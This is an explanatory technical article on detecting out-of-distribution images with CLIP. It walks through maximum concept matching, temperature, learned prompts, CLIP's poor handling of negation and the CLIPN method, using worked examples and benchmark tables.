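# Detecting out-of-distribution images with vision-language models and learned negative prompts

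## Recognising images outside the known classes with CLIP

An image classifier assigns every image to a class from a fixed list, so a classifier for cats, dogs and horses will label a photo of a tiger as one of the three. Images that belong to a listed class are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD detection is the task of identifying OOD images so that the system can decline to label them.

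Much recent work on the task uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI that compares images with text. Given a list of class names, CLIP can classify images without further training. But it has no output that means "none of these", and adding "not" to the text helps little because CLIP handles negation badly. Researchers have therefore turned to negative prompts, which are extra text inputs meant to match images that are not of a given class. These prompts are usually made of learned vectors instead of words, and most are trained only on images of the known classes. It is unclear whether they will still work when the outliers are of a new kind or the class names are new.

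A detector gives each image x a score S(x), which should be high for ID images and low for OOD images. If S(x) reaches the threshold λ, the system accepts the image and labels it as usual; otherwise it rejects the image. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, choose λ so that a high fraction of ID images, such as 95%, scores above it. At 95%, the detector wrongly rejects the other 5% of ID images. Choosing λ this way also requires a set of ID images, even if the detector needs no images for anything else.

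For CLIP, Ming and colleagues define "out-of-distribution" (OOD) relative to the class names of the task. Older work used the phrase to mean "unlike the training data", but CLIP's training data covers so much that this definition stops being useful. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, a survey by Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), adopts the same definition as Ming and colleagues, under which an image is OOD if it belongs to none of the class texts that the user provides. CLIP's training data almost certainly includes tigers, but a tiger is still OOD for the cat, dog and horse classifier. It becomes in-distribution (ID) when the user adds "tiger" to the list.

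### From similarities to a score

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (512 numbers in CLIP-B/16, the version that most of this research uses), and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each step of this contrastive training took a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders to move every image's vector towards the vector of its own text and away from the vectors of the other 32,767 texts.

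CLIP measures agreement by cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP similarities between photos and class names fall in a narrow range, so everything that follows depends on differences of a few hundredths. In one of Ming and colleagues' experiments, 95% of ID images had a best similarity above roughly 0.26, while an OOD image's second-best similarity was around 0.23.

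To classify an image, CLIP first needs a text for each class. A positive prompt such as "a photo of a cat" works better than the bare name, since the texts in CLIP's training data were rarely single words; Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on the ImageNet dataset from this template alone. CLIP then computes the similarity $s_k$ between the image and each of the K prompts, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

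$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here τ is the temperature. Lowering τ increases the differences between the scaled similarities. CLIP learned its temperature during training, with a minimum of 0.01 so that the similarities were never multiplied by more than 100.

Ming and colleagues take the largest of these K probabilities as their score and call it maximum concept matching, or MCM:

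$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \; p(k \mid x)$$

The idea adapts the method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which used the largest softmax probability of an ordinary classifier in the same way. An ID image should match one class name much better than the rest, while an OOD image should match all of them about equally badly, which spreads the probability out and lowers the maximum.

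An example with invented similarities shows how an OOD image can score almost as high as an ID image. The ID classes are cat, dog and horse, and the temperature is 0.01. A photo of a cat has similarities of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.22 to the three prompts. Dividing by 0.01 gives 30, 24 and 22, and the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), so the photo's score is 0.997. A photo of a tiger, which is outside the ID classes, has similarities of 0.27, 0.23 and 0.22, and its score is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵), or 0.976.

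The probabilities must add up to 1 over the three class names, so a score of 0.976 means that "cat" clearly fits the picture better than "dog" or "horse", but not that "cat" describes it well. The softmax also discards the overall level of the similarities. If we subtract 0.20 from all three of the cat photo's similarities, none of the names fits it well, yet the score is still 0.997. Negative prompts address this weakness by giving the tiger something else to match.

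### How researchers measure a detector

Whether 0.976 is low enough to reject the tiger depends on the scores of the other ID images. If 95% of them scored above 0.98, a threshold of 0.98 would accept those images and reject the tiger. Liang, Li and Srikant define two standard measures of how well scores separate ID from OOD images in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017).

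FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. AUROC summarises the ranking over all thresholds, while FPR95 measures errors at only one, so a detector with a good AUROC can still accept many OOD images at that threshold.

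Neither number depends on how common OOD images are, but the share of accepted or rejected images that are misclassified does. Suppose 100 images in every 1,000 are OOD and the detector's FPR95 is 43%. It accepts 855 ID images and 43 OOD images, so about one accepted image in 21 is OOD. It rejects 57 OOD images and 45 ID images, so nearly half of its rejections are wrong.

The usual test uses ImageNet-1k, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, as the ID data. For the outliers, Huang and Li compiled four sets in *MOS* (2021), choosing classes by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet. Ming and colleagues ran MCM on all four with CLIP-B/16 at a temperature of 1.

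| OOD set | Contents | Images | MCM: FPR95 | MCM: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 plant classes | 10,000 | 30.91% | 94.61% |
| SUN | 50 nature-related scene classes | 10,000 | 37.59% | 92.57% |
| Places | 50 scene classes | 10,000 | 44.69% | 89.77% |
| Textures | textural patterns | 5,640 | 57.77% | 86.11% |
| Average | | | 42.74% | 90.77% |

On iNaturalist, about 3,100 of the 10,000 plant photos pass as ImageNet objects. That is a poor safeguard but a fair result for a method given only the class names. Huang and Li's detector, which they fine-tuned on ImageNet, averaged 39.97%, and MCM with the larger CLIP-L/14 reached 38.17%. Training can still help, as Ming and colleagues got 35.92% when they trained a linear classifier on CLIP-B's image vectors and used a different score, known as energy.

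The number of ID classes seems to matter a good deal. MCM's average FPR95 rose from 0.33% with ten ImageNet classes as ID to 32.58% with 100. With more classes, an OOD image is more likely to resemble one of the class names by chance. The ID classes are also more similar to each other, so even a good ID photo matches other classes nearly as well as its own.

These four sets are still commonly used, including in *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), though Miyai and colleagues warn that their images differ greatly in meaning from the ImageNet classes and may be easy to tell apart from them. MCM is also still used. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats it as a strong baseline for medical images, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) bases its theory on a version of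 MCM's score and threshold.

### Why the temperature matters

The worked example used a temperature of 0.01 because that is CLIP's usual setting for classification, but it works badly for MCM. For example, a third invented photo might show a fluffy dog that looks rather like a cat, with similarities of 0.28 to "cat", 0.29 to "dog" and 0.20 to "horse".

| Photo | cat | dog | horse | MCM at τ = 0.01 | MCM at τ = 1 |
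|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (ID) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.997 | 0.349 |
| Fluffy dog (ID) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.731 | 0.344 |
| Tiger (OOD) | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.976 | 0.343 |

At 0.01 the dog scores far below the tiger, so any threshold that keeps the dog lets the tiger in. At 1 the scores are squeezed together just above one third, the lowest value possible with three classes, but they come in the right order. Only the order counts for FPR95 and AUROC. At a low temperature the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the best name and the runner-up, which punishes an ID image for having a close sibling on the list. At a high temperature it is approximately

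$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity over all K names. One close sibling barely moves that average when the list is long.

Measurements in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) fit this account. The paper compared CLIP's default temperature with a tuned one. On Oxford-Pets, where the classes are breeds, many of them similar, the default temperature gave an average FPR95 of 28.00% and the tuned one gave 3.02%. On Caltech-101, whose classes are more varied, the figures were 17.88% and 15.28%.

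Scoring an image by its highest raw similarity, without the softmax, does much worse on ImageNet-1k, with an average FPR95 of 69.08% in Ming and colleagues' tests. They also proved that the softmax cannot raise the false positive rate if an OOD image's similarities are sufficiently even across the class names and the temperature is above a certain bound. For 100 ImageNet classes against iNaturalist, they estimated this bound at about 0.65, so the theorem applies at a temperature of 1 but not at 0.01.

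### Learning the prompt instead of writing it

The wording of a prompt has a large effect on CLIP's accuracy. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2021) reports that on one dataset, adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than five percentage points. Its method, Context Optimization (CoOp), trains the prompt instead of finding its wording by trial and error. Nearly all learned negative prompts derive from CoOp.

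CoOp keeps the class name and swaps the words around it for M context vectors:

$$t_k = [V]_1 [V]_2 \dots [V]_M [\text{CLASS}_k]$$

Each [V] is a vector of 512 numbers, the same size as one of CLIP's word vectors, but it need not correspond to any word. CoOp trains only these context vectors and keeps both encoders frozen. For each training image, it computes the softmax probabilities above and the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), where y is the correct class. It then backpropagates the loss through the text encoder and updates the context vectors to make the correct class more probable.

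Zhou and colleagues offer two versions. In the first, all classes share one context, which has 8,192 learned numbers when M = 16. In the second, each class has its own context, for a total of about 8.2 million numbers with 1,000 classes. They found the second version useful for some fine-grained tasks. The same choice matters for negative prompts, because one class's context has no obvious use for a class added later.

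The training sets contain only 1 to 16 images per class. With 16, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 percentage points on average over 11 datasets. However, *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) points out that the learned prompt is generally a continuous vector, so people cannot read how its meaning has changed.

CoOp's loss trains prompts only to tell the known classes apart, such as cats from dogs and horses, and involves no outliers. Even so, Ming and Li found that CoOp can help with OOD detection. On ImageNet-1k, CoOp with 16 images per class and the MCM score had an average FPR95 of 37.74%, compared with 42.74% for the hand-written prompt. They attributed such gains to changes in the angles between prompts and images. On Caltech-101, for example, the learned prompts were a few degrees closer to ID images and slightly further from OOD ones.

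CoOp's benefit depends on the temperature, though. On Caltech-101, it cut FPR95 from 15.28% to 6.41% with a tuned temperature but raised it from 17.88% to 26.66% at CLIP's default. Positive prompts alone can therefore improve or worsen detection considerably, so any method that adds negative prompts has to show an improvement over CoOp as well as plain CLIP.

### What "zero-shot" and "novel" mean

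Papers on CLIP describe their methods as "zero-shot" in several senses, so a comparison between two such methods can easily be unfair. The term used to mean recognising object classes that were absent from training, but Radford and colleagues had already extended it to whole datasets that CLIP had not trained on. It has three uses in OOD detection that need to be distinguished.

- **Class names only.** The detector has CLIP and a list of names. MCM works this way.
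- **Extra training on unrelated data.** The detector sees no images from the ID dataset, but its makers have trained it further on something else. CLIPN, which adds a second text encoder to CLIP, trains on a general collection of captioned images. Miyai and colleagues count it as zero-shot, since their definition rules out ID images and nothing more.
- **A few ID images per class, but no OOD images.** Here "zero" refers to the outliers. Miyai and colleagues call this few-shot, which is clearer.

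Most methods that learn negative prompts train on a few ID images per class. *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegPrompt, which uses 16 ID images per class and no outliers. Miyai and colleagues list NegPrompt under both zero-shot and few-shot methods in their overview table.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, object to dividing methods by the number of ID images they use. They argue that this ignores text, although a method may have been given a good deal of text about possible outliers. They instead sort methods by whether they use outlier images and whether they use outlier texts. The objection is sound, because a detector with a list of ten thousand decoy words has much more information than MCM, even though it has seen no more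 images.

"Novel" is just as slippery, because at least four things can change between training and use.

The outliers at test time may come from classes the detector did not see in training. For example, a detector that has learned to reject tigers may be shown a tractor. Every OOD test involves this to some degree, and for a method trained only on ID images, every outlier comes from an unseen class.

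A user may add a new ID class, such as "rabbit", without having any photos of it to train on. Li, Pang and colleagues test this setting, which they call open-vocabulary OOD detection, by training on images from 10% of the ImageNet classes and then supplying all 1,000 names. Learned prompts may work poorly for the new classes. In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022), a follow-up to CoOp, Zhou and colleagues found that CoOp's learned context does not generalise well to unseen classes, even within the same dataset.

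The style of the images may change while the classes stay the same. A pencil sketch of a cat is still a cat, so a good detector should accept it. Miyai and colleagues use the term full-spectrum detection for tests that mix restyled or corrupted ID images with ordinary ones.

Finally, the proportions of the classes may change. For example, twice as many horse images may arrive, though horses look the same as before. Statisticians call this label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines it as a change in p(y), the frequency of each class, while p(x | y), the distribution of images within each class, stays fixed. Label shift doesn't change the MCM score of any single image, but if the classes that CLIP tends to confuse become more common, fewer than 95% of ID images will pass the threshold.

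Here, "novel labels" means new OOD classes and new ID class names, not label shift. A method can handle one kind of novel label and fail on the other. For example, a negative prompt might reject both tractors and tigers while the ID list stays fixed, but fail when "rabbit" replaces "cat" in that list.

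## Why the word "not" fails in a CLIP prompt

Negative prompts have to be learned because CLIP does not place the sentence "not a photo of a cat" near pictures of other things. If it did, the detector could simply add that sentence alongside "a photo of a cat" to give the tiger something else to match, since the sentence is false of every cat photo and true of every tiger photo.

Adding "not" to a prompt changes CLIP's similarity scores too little, and for the wrong images. Suppose that adding it to the cat prompt raises the prompt's similarity to every photo by 0.01. The cat photo from the earlier example then has a similarity of 0.31 to "not a photo of a cat", and the tiger has 0.28. Including this prompt as a fourth text in the softmax, at a temperature of 0.01, lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.997 to 0.269 for the cat photo and from 0.976 to 0.267 for the tiger. A useful negative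 prompt would lower the tiger's probability by a larger share, but this one lowers both by about the same share, so it doesn't help separate the two photos.

### Tests with one image and two texts

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts*, gave CLIP one image and two texts at a time. For a photo of an elephant, "a photo of an elephant" got a probability of 1.00 and "a photo of a dog" got 0.00. When they put "not" in front of both texts, the probabilities stayed the same, so "not a photo of an elephant" got 1.00 even though it was false and "not a photo of a dog" was true. They also found that "not a photo of a cat" matches a cat photo better than a tiger photo, which is the reverse of what a detector needs.

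CLIP does react to "not", which changed the probabilities considerably in trials where neither text named the object in the picture. In one trial, "a photo of a dog" got 0.71 and "a photo of a cat" got 0.29. Adding "not" to the cat text alone raised its probability to 0.66. In another trial, with a photo of a cat, "a photo of an elephant" got 0.02 against "a photo of a dog", while "not a photo of an elephant" got 0.56 against the same dog text. If the trials used CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, "not" raised the similarity between text and image by about 0.016 in the first trial and 0.041 in the second.

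Nie and colleagues count this as more evidence that CLIP does not understand "not". That seems too harsh, since the text with "not" was true in both trials. The same doubt applies to their largest test, which used the four OOD sets described earlier. For each photo and each ImageNet class, CLIP had to choose between "a photo of a [class]" and "not a photo of a [class]", and it mostly chose the second. That choice was always correct, because none of these photos shows an ImageNet class. The test included no ID photos, so it doesn't show whether CLIP would also choose "not a photo of a cat" for a real cat photo.

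*Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on photos of faces with 40 labelled attributes, such as glasses. For each attribute, CLIP had to choose between a text that affirmed it and one that denied it with "not" or "no". Average accuracy was 60.8%, with equal weight on faces that have the attribute and faces that lack it, while guessing gives 50%. Some attributes, such as "attractive", are matters of taste, which limits any model's score. Still, the signal from "not" looks real but weak. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports similar failures with cat and dog photos, which is why CLIPN was given its second text encoder.

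### NegBench

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces NegBench, the largest of these tests. Its 79,239 examples use photos, videos and chest X-rays, and cover 18 variations of two tasks. In the retrieval task, a model searches a collection for images that fit a query such as "a beach with no people". In the multiple-choice task, it chooses the one true caption for an image from four options, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

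Each caption started from a photo with known contents and an absent object that often appears alongside the objects present. Templates produced captions that describe one object as present, one as absent, or one of each, and a language model reworded them. For a photo with a person but no fork, the true caption was "A person is present in this image, but there's no fork", and one of the false captions was "No person is present in this image."

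Most CLIP models scored close to 25%. The best result was 39%, by OpenAI's CLIP on photos from the COCO dataset, though an appendix table gives the same model 16.27% on COCO, which is also poor. On photos from another dataset, VOC2007, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the true caption affirmed something and 3% of the time when it denied something.

A model that could not understand the negated captions at all would guess and get about 25%, so a score of 3% suggests a systematic error. The true caption in these questions names something that is not in the photo, while a false one may deny something that is. A model that matches the nouns and ignores the "not" will therefore pick the false caption, as CLIP did with the elephant. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias. The name is slightly misleading, because CLIP chose negated captions very often but treated them as affirmations.

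In a direct comparison of text vectors, using 24 affirmative and 24 negated wordings for each object, CLIP's vectors for the two groups overlapped in a two-dimensional projection. Sentence Transformer, a text-only model, separated the captions both by object and by negation. Making CLIP larger, from 86 million to 632 million parameters in the image encoder, did not help. LLaVA, a chatbot that combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model, did much better, which suggests that the problem is mainly in how CLIP handles text.

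A "not a photo of a cat" prompt can only work if cat photos match it badly. CLIP gets this wrong on NegBench's negation questions, although NegBench does not test OOD detection.

### Why training leaves "not" with so little effect

People seldom caption a photo with what is missing from it. Park and colleagues found negation words in 0.70% of the captions in LAION-400M, a public dataset used to train open versions of CLIP, and in 0.75% and 0.93% of the captions in two larger datasets. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for a figure of at most 0.7%, which is slightly too low as a general limit. OpenAI has not released the data for the original CLIP, so its rate is unknown.

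Many of these captions also provide no information about absence, because the negation is unrelated to what the picture shows. One caption in LAION-400M, for a rib recipe, includes the sentence "You will NOT fail with this technique". Another is about changing a car battery without losing settings.

The contrastive loss also rarely penalises CLIP for ignoring "not". For that to happen, the same batch would need to contain "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", each with its own picture. At LAION-400M's rate, only about 230 captions in a batch of 32,768 would contain a negation word, and Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that such pairs rarely occur together. The nouns are nearly always enough to find the right caption, so CLIP can reach a low loss while treating a sentence as a bag of words.

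*Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the rarity of negated captions is only part of the problem, because adding more of them has not fixed it. The paper also faults how these models define and compare the relation between image and text. The results of the fixes tried so far give this view some support.

### Repair by fine-tuning

Park and colleagues generated 229,000 captions with negation and used them to train NegationCLIP, changing only the text encoder. For most of these captions, a language model was given an ordinary COCO caption and named an object that might be in the scene. A second model with access to the image checked that the object was absent, and the first then added to the caption that it was missing. The rest came from image questions whose answer was "no", so they also cover actions and attributes.

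After the fine-tuning, CLIP-B/16's accuracy at choosing between a statement that something is present and a statement that it is absent rose from 69.48% to 80.52%. On NegRefCOCOg, where the model must find which of two image regions fits a negated description, it rose from 58.64% to 64.32%. Part of each gain came from the extra training alone, because fine-tuning on the same images with their original captions gave 73.97% and 60.91%. ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 66.71% to 66.33%. OOD detection was not tested.

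Xu (2026), in *Omni-NegCLIP*, found a gap in this repair by separating two kinds of negation. A caption can deny something that is in the image, which makes it false, or something that is absent, which makes it true. NegationCLIP was trained on the second kind, and an earlier model, CoN-CLIP, was trained on the first. Xu tested both models and a new one trained on both kinds, using CLIP-B/32. Guessing gives 50% on each test.

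| Model | Denies something present (CC-Neg) | Denies something absent (NegRefCOCOg) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.70% | 57.73% |
| CoN-CLIP | 99.70% | 55.23% |
| NegationCLIP | 66.20% | 63.86% |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.60% | 64.55% |

A detector would need both abilities, because "not a photo of a cat" has to match cats badly and tigers well. NegationCLIP barely improved on the first. The scores above 99% may also be misleading, because the negated caption in CC-Neg is always false, so a model can do well by avoiding any caption that contains "not". Alhamoud and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP moves negated captions towards a single point regardless of the object, so "no cat" and "no dog" end up with nearly the same vector. Xu did not test OOD detection either.

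### Repair by adding a module

CLIPGlasses, by Xiao and colleagues, leaves CLIP frozen and corrects its similarity score afterwards. One added module, the Lens, takes the text vector for a phrase such as "no dog" and estimates the vector for the thing denied, "dog". Another, the Frame, looks at the text and the image and predicts a weight λ between 0 and 1. The corrected score is

$$S = S_{\text{CLIP}} - \lambda \, \max(S_{\text{denied}}, 0)$$

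where $S_{\text{denied}}$ is the similarity between the image and the denied thing. A small classifier switches the correction off for texts without negation, which helps to explain why ImageNet accuracy fell only from 53.87% to 53.28%.

After training on CC-Neg, CLIPGlasses scored 96.56% on held-out examples from the same dataset but 34.51% on NegBench's multiple-choice questions for COCO. CoN-CLIP scored 99.70% and 25.70% on the same two tests. Most of their ability to handle negation evidently depends on captions being written in the style of the training set.

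Xiao and colleagues did not test the method on OOD detection, and it may not suit the task. The subtraction works well for "a street with no dog" because a picture can still match the street. "Not a photo of a cat" specifies almost nothing that the image should contain, so after the formula subtracts the cat, little remains for a picture of a tiger or a tractor to match. A negative prompt must score low on cats and also score higher than the class names on OOD images.

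### Repair by steering

Sammani and colleagues tested whether CLIP's text encoder encodes negation. They had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions, then trained a linear classifier to tell the original and negated captions apart from the encoder's internal vectors. At the fourth layer, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time. This is limited evidence that CLIP encodes negation, because the classifier only had to detect that a caption contains a negation, not what it denies.

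The classifier's weights define a direction from ordinary captions towards negated ones. To steer CLIP, they shift the internal vector h of a negated query along this direction at every layer:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha \, \lVert h \rVert \, w$$

Here w is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the push. The best α was 0.13, and larger values damaged the rest of the meaning.

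They measured image retrieval with 900 short negated queries on 25,000 photos, using a multimodal language model as the judge. Steering raised the share of correct first results from 44.9% to 54.3%. The CLIP model that Alhamoud and colleagues had fine-tuned on millions of negated captions reached 53.1%, and it scored slightly higher than steering when smaller models were the judges. On ten queries for unusual scenes, such as "a giraffe but not outdoors", steering got the first result right eight times, plain CLIP six times and the fine-tuned model five times. This small sample is weak evidence that fine-tuning on negated captions can make CLIP less reliable on unfamiliar images, which would be a serious drawback for an OOD detector. They did not test OOD detection.

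### A negative prompt does not have to mean "not"

All three repairs are meant to make CLIP treat an English sentence according to its meaning. An OOD detector only compares vectors, so it can work without this. It needs a vector that OOD images match better than any class name, and that ID images match worse than their own class name. The score doesn't depend on whether the vector means "not a cat" or anything else a person could put into words.

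Suppose training finds a vector with a similarity of 0.25 to the cat photo and 0.29 to the tiger photo. If this vector replaces "not a photo of a cat" in the softmax, the cat photo's score drops only slightly, from 0.997 to 0.991, while the tiger photo's score drops from 0.976 to 0.119.

Learned context vectors make such a prompt possible because they are not limited to the vectors of real words. Nie and colleagues' method learns separate negative prompts for each class, and even including the class name made little difference. In one comparison with 100 ImageNet classes as ID, the average FPR95 was 21.94% for negative prompts with the class name and 22.48% for those without it. Li and colleagues keep the name in NegPrompt, but their training also positions the negative prompts, pushing them away from ID images while holding them close to the positive prompts.

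## CLIPN: a second text encoder trained for negation

CLIPN, short for "CLIP saying no", was the first method to train CLIP on negation for OOD detection. Wang and colleagues left the original CLIP unchanged and added a second text encoder that processes only negated prompts. CLIPN therefore has two vectors for every class name, such as "cat" and "no cat". A photo of a tiger should match "no cat" better than "cat".

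### Building the "no" encoder

CLIPN's image encoder and standard text encoder come from CLIP. Training doesn't change them, so CLIPN classifies ID images exactly as CLIP would. The "no" text encoder starts as a copy of the standard one, and training adjusts all of its parameters, about 37.8 million in the ViT-B/32 version. CoOp trains only a few thousand parameters when it uses a shared context.

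Training also needs a negated text for each image, and Wang and colleagues tried two ways of making one. The simpler way is to put a hand-written phrase such as "a photo without", chosen at random from a pool, in front of an ordinary caption. The other is to replace the negative words with 16 learned vectors, much like CoOp's context vectors, and train them together with the encoder. Unlike CoOp's vectors, these are combined with captions on many subjects, so they cannot depend on a fixed list of classes.

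The captions come from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images. The version used in *TripletCLIP* (2024) had 2.6 million image-text pairs. Wang and colleagues went through the collection ten times in batches of 2,048, or about 13,000 updates if their version was the same size.

### The two losses

Each batch contains N images, their N captions and the N negated captions. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image i and caption j, and $s^{\text{no}}_{ij}$ the similarity between image i and the negated version of caption j. CLIPN turns the two into a probability that the negated version fits better:

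$$p^{\text{no}}_{ij} = \frac{e^{s^{\text{no}}_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + e^{s^{\text{no}}_{ij}/\tau}}$$

This probability should be low when the caption belongs to the image and high when it belongs to another image. The image-text binary-opposite loss penalises departures from that rule:

$$L_{\text{ITBO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log\left(1 - p^{\text{no}}_{ii}\right) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \log p^{\text{no}}_{ij}$$

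The sum over matching pairs keeps "not a photo of a cat" from fitting a cat photo well, as it does in CLIP. On its own, this sum would let the encoder move every negated caption away from all images, and CLIPN would never reject anything. The sum over mismatched pairs prevents that by requiring "a photo without a cat" to fit pictures of other things.

The two competing texts contain the same nouns, unlike in CLIP's own training, so nouns alone can't distinguish them. The "no" encoder doesn't have to detect the negation, because every text it receives is negated.

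The rule mislabels some pairs. If a batch contains two dog photos, the loss treats "a photo without a dog", made from the first photo's caption, as a true description of the second. Web captions repeat common subjects, so this must happen fairly often in batches of 2,048.

The text semantic-opposite loss compares only texts. With $g_i$ as the vector of a caption and $g^{\text{no}}_i$ as the vector of its negated version, both scaled to length 1, it is

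$$L_{\text{TSO}} = 2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \lVert g_i - g^{\text{no}}_i \rVert$$

Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the loss reaches zero when the two vectors in every pair point in opposite directions. (The formula in the paper also divides the 2 by N, which shifts the loss by a constant and doesn't affect training.) This loss prevents the negated vector from staying close to the caption's vector. If the two were nearly equal, $p^{\text{no}}$ would be close to 0.5 for every image and would not help detection.

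CLIPN adds the two losses, which partly conflict. If "no cat" were exactly opposite to "cat", the tiger photo from earlier would have a similarity of 0.27 to "cat" and −0.27 to "no cat", and $p^{\text{no}}$ would be practically zero. CLIPN would then accept the tiger, along with any other photo that has a positive similarity to the class name. The binary-opposite loss penalises that outcome, so training has to reach a compromise between the two losses.

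### Two decision rules

At test time, class names replace the captions. The standard text encoder gives softmax probabilities $p_j$ over the ID classes, and the "no" encoder gives a second probability, $p^{\text{no}}_j$, for each class.

Under the competing-to-win rule, CLIPN finds the most probable class and rejects the image if $p^{\text{no}}$ for that class is above 0.5. The score is $1 - p^{\text{no}}$. Wang and colleagues call this rule slightly aggressive because it can fail when the top class is only a little more probable than the others. For example, if CLIP narrowly mistakes a cat for a dog, the rule checks only "no dog", which is true of the photo, so CLIPN rejects the image.

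The agreeing-to-differ rule uses all the classes. It multiplies each class probability by $1 - p^{\text{no}}_j$ and assigns what is left over to an extra "unknown" class:

$$p_{\text{unknown}} = 1 - \sum_{j} \left(1 - p^{\text{no}}_j\right) p_j$$

CLIPN rejects the image if $p_{\text{unknown}}$ is larger than every $p_j$, and the score is $1 - p_{\text{unknown}}$.

The earlier cat and tiger photos can illustrate both rules. Suppose the temperature is 0.01 and the trained encoder gives "no cat" a similarity of 0.26 to the cat photo and 0.28 to the tiger photo, while "no dog" and "no horse" each have a similarity of 0.29 to both photos.

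| | Cat (ID) | Tiger (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "cat" | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Similarity to "no cat" | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Probability of "cat" among the three classes | 0.997 | 0.976 |
| $p^{\text{no}}$ for "cat" | 0.018 | 0.731 |
| Competing-to-win score | 0.982 | 0.269 |
| Agreeing-to-differ score | 0.979 | 0.262 |
| $p_{\text{unknown}}$ | 0.021 | 0.738 |

Both scores now separate the photos widely, which the class probabilities alone did not, but the two built-in decision rules disagree about the tiger. Competing-to-win rejects it because $p^{\text{no}}$ for "cat" is 0.731, above 0.5. Agreeing-to-differ accepts it because $p_{\text{unknown}}$ is 0.738, below the 0.976 probability of "cat" before the multiplication. Because that probability is so high, $p^{\text{no}}$ would have to reach about 0.975 for agreeing-to-differ to reject the tiger. The rule would reject it easily if it compared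 $p_{\text{unknown}}$ with the probabilities after the multiplication.

Wang and colleagues call both rules threshold-free because neither needs a cut-off chosen from ID images. But FPR95 and AUROC use only the scores, so the main results don't test the rules' built-in decisions. A smaller experiment tests them with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers (both contain tiny photos). Agreeing-to-differ accepted 45 outliers, while thresholding the largest softmax probability at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 accepted 666, 410 and 171. The comparison doesn't report how many ID images each method rejected, so the lower count could reflect a stricter rule.

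### Results on ImageNet-1k

In 2023, CLIPN had the best average among the methods that Wang and colleagues compared on ImageNet-1k and the four usual OOD sets. These are the results with ViT-B/16, averaged over three training runs for CLIPN:

| FPR95 | MCM | CLIPN, competing-to-win | CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.91% | 28.58% | 23.94% |
| SUN | 37.59% | 31.64% | 26.17% |
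| Places | 44.69% | 37.55% | 33.45% |
| Textures | 57.77% | 56.59% | 40.83% |
| Average | 42.74% | 38.59% | 31.10% |
| Average AUROC | 90.77% | 86.35% | 93.10% |

Competing-to-win has a lower FPR95 than MCM but a clearly worse AUROC, so its advantage depends on the threshold. Agreeing-to-differ is better on both measures.

The comparison with MCM is inexact because the two methods used different versions of CLIP. Wang and colleagues built CLIPN on an open version trained on the LAION-2B dataset, but copied the MCM figures from Ming and colleagues, who used OpenAI's CLIP. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data detect outliers better than LAION models with the same ID accuracy, so the mismatch may, if anything, have put CLIPN at a disadvantage. Among the methods that Wang and colleagues ran themselves, MaxLogit did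 best, with an average FPR95 of 52.49%. It scores an image by its highest raw similarity to a class name.

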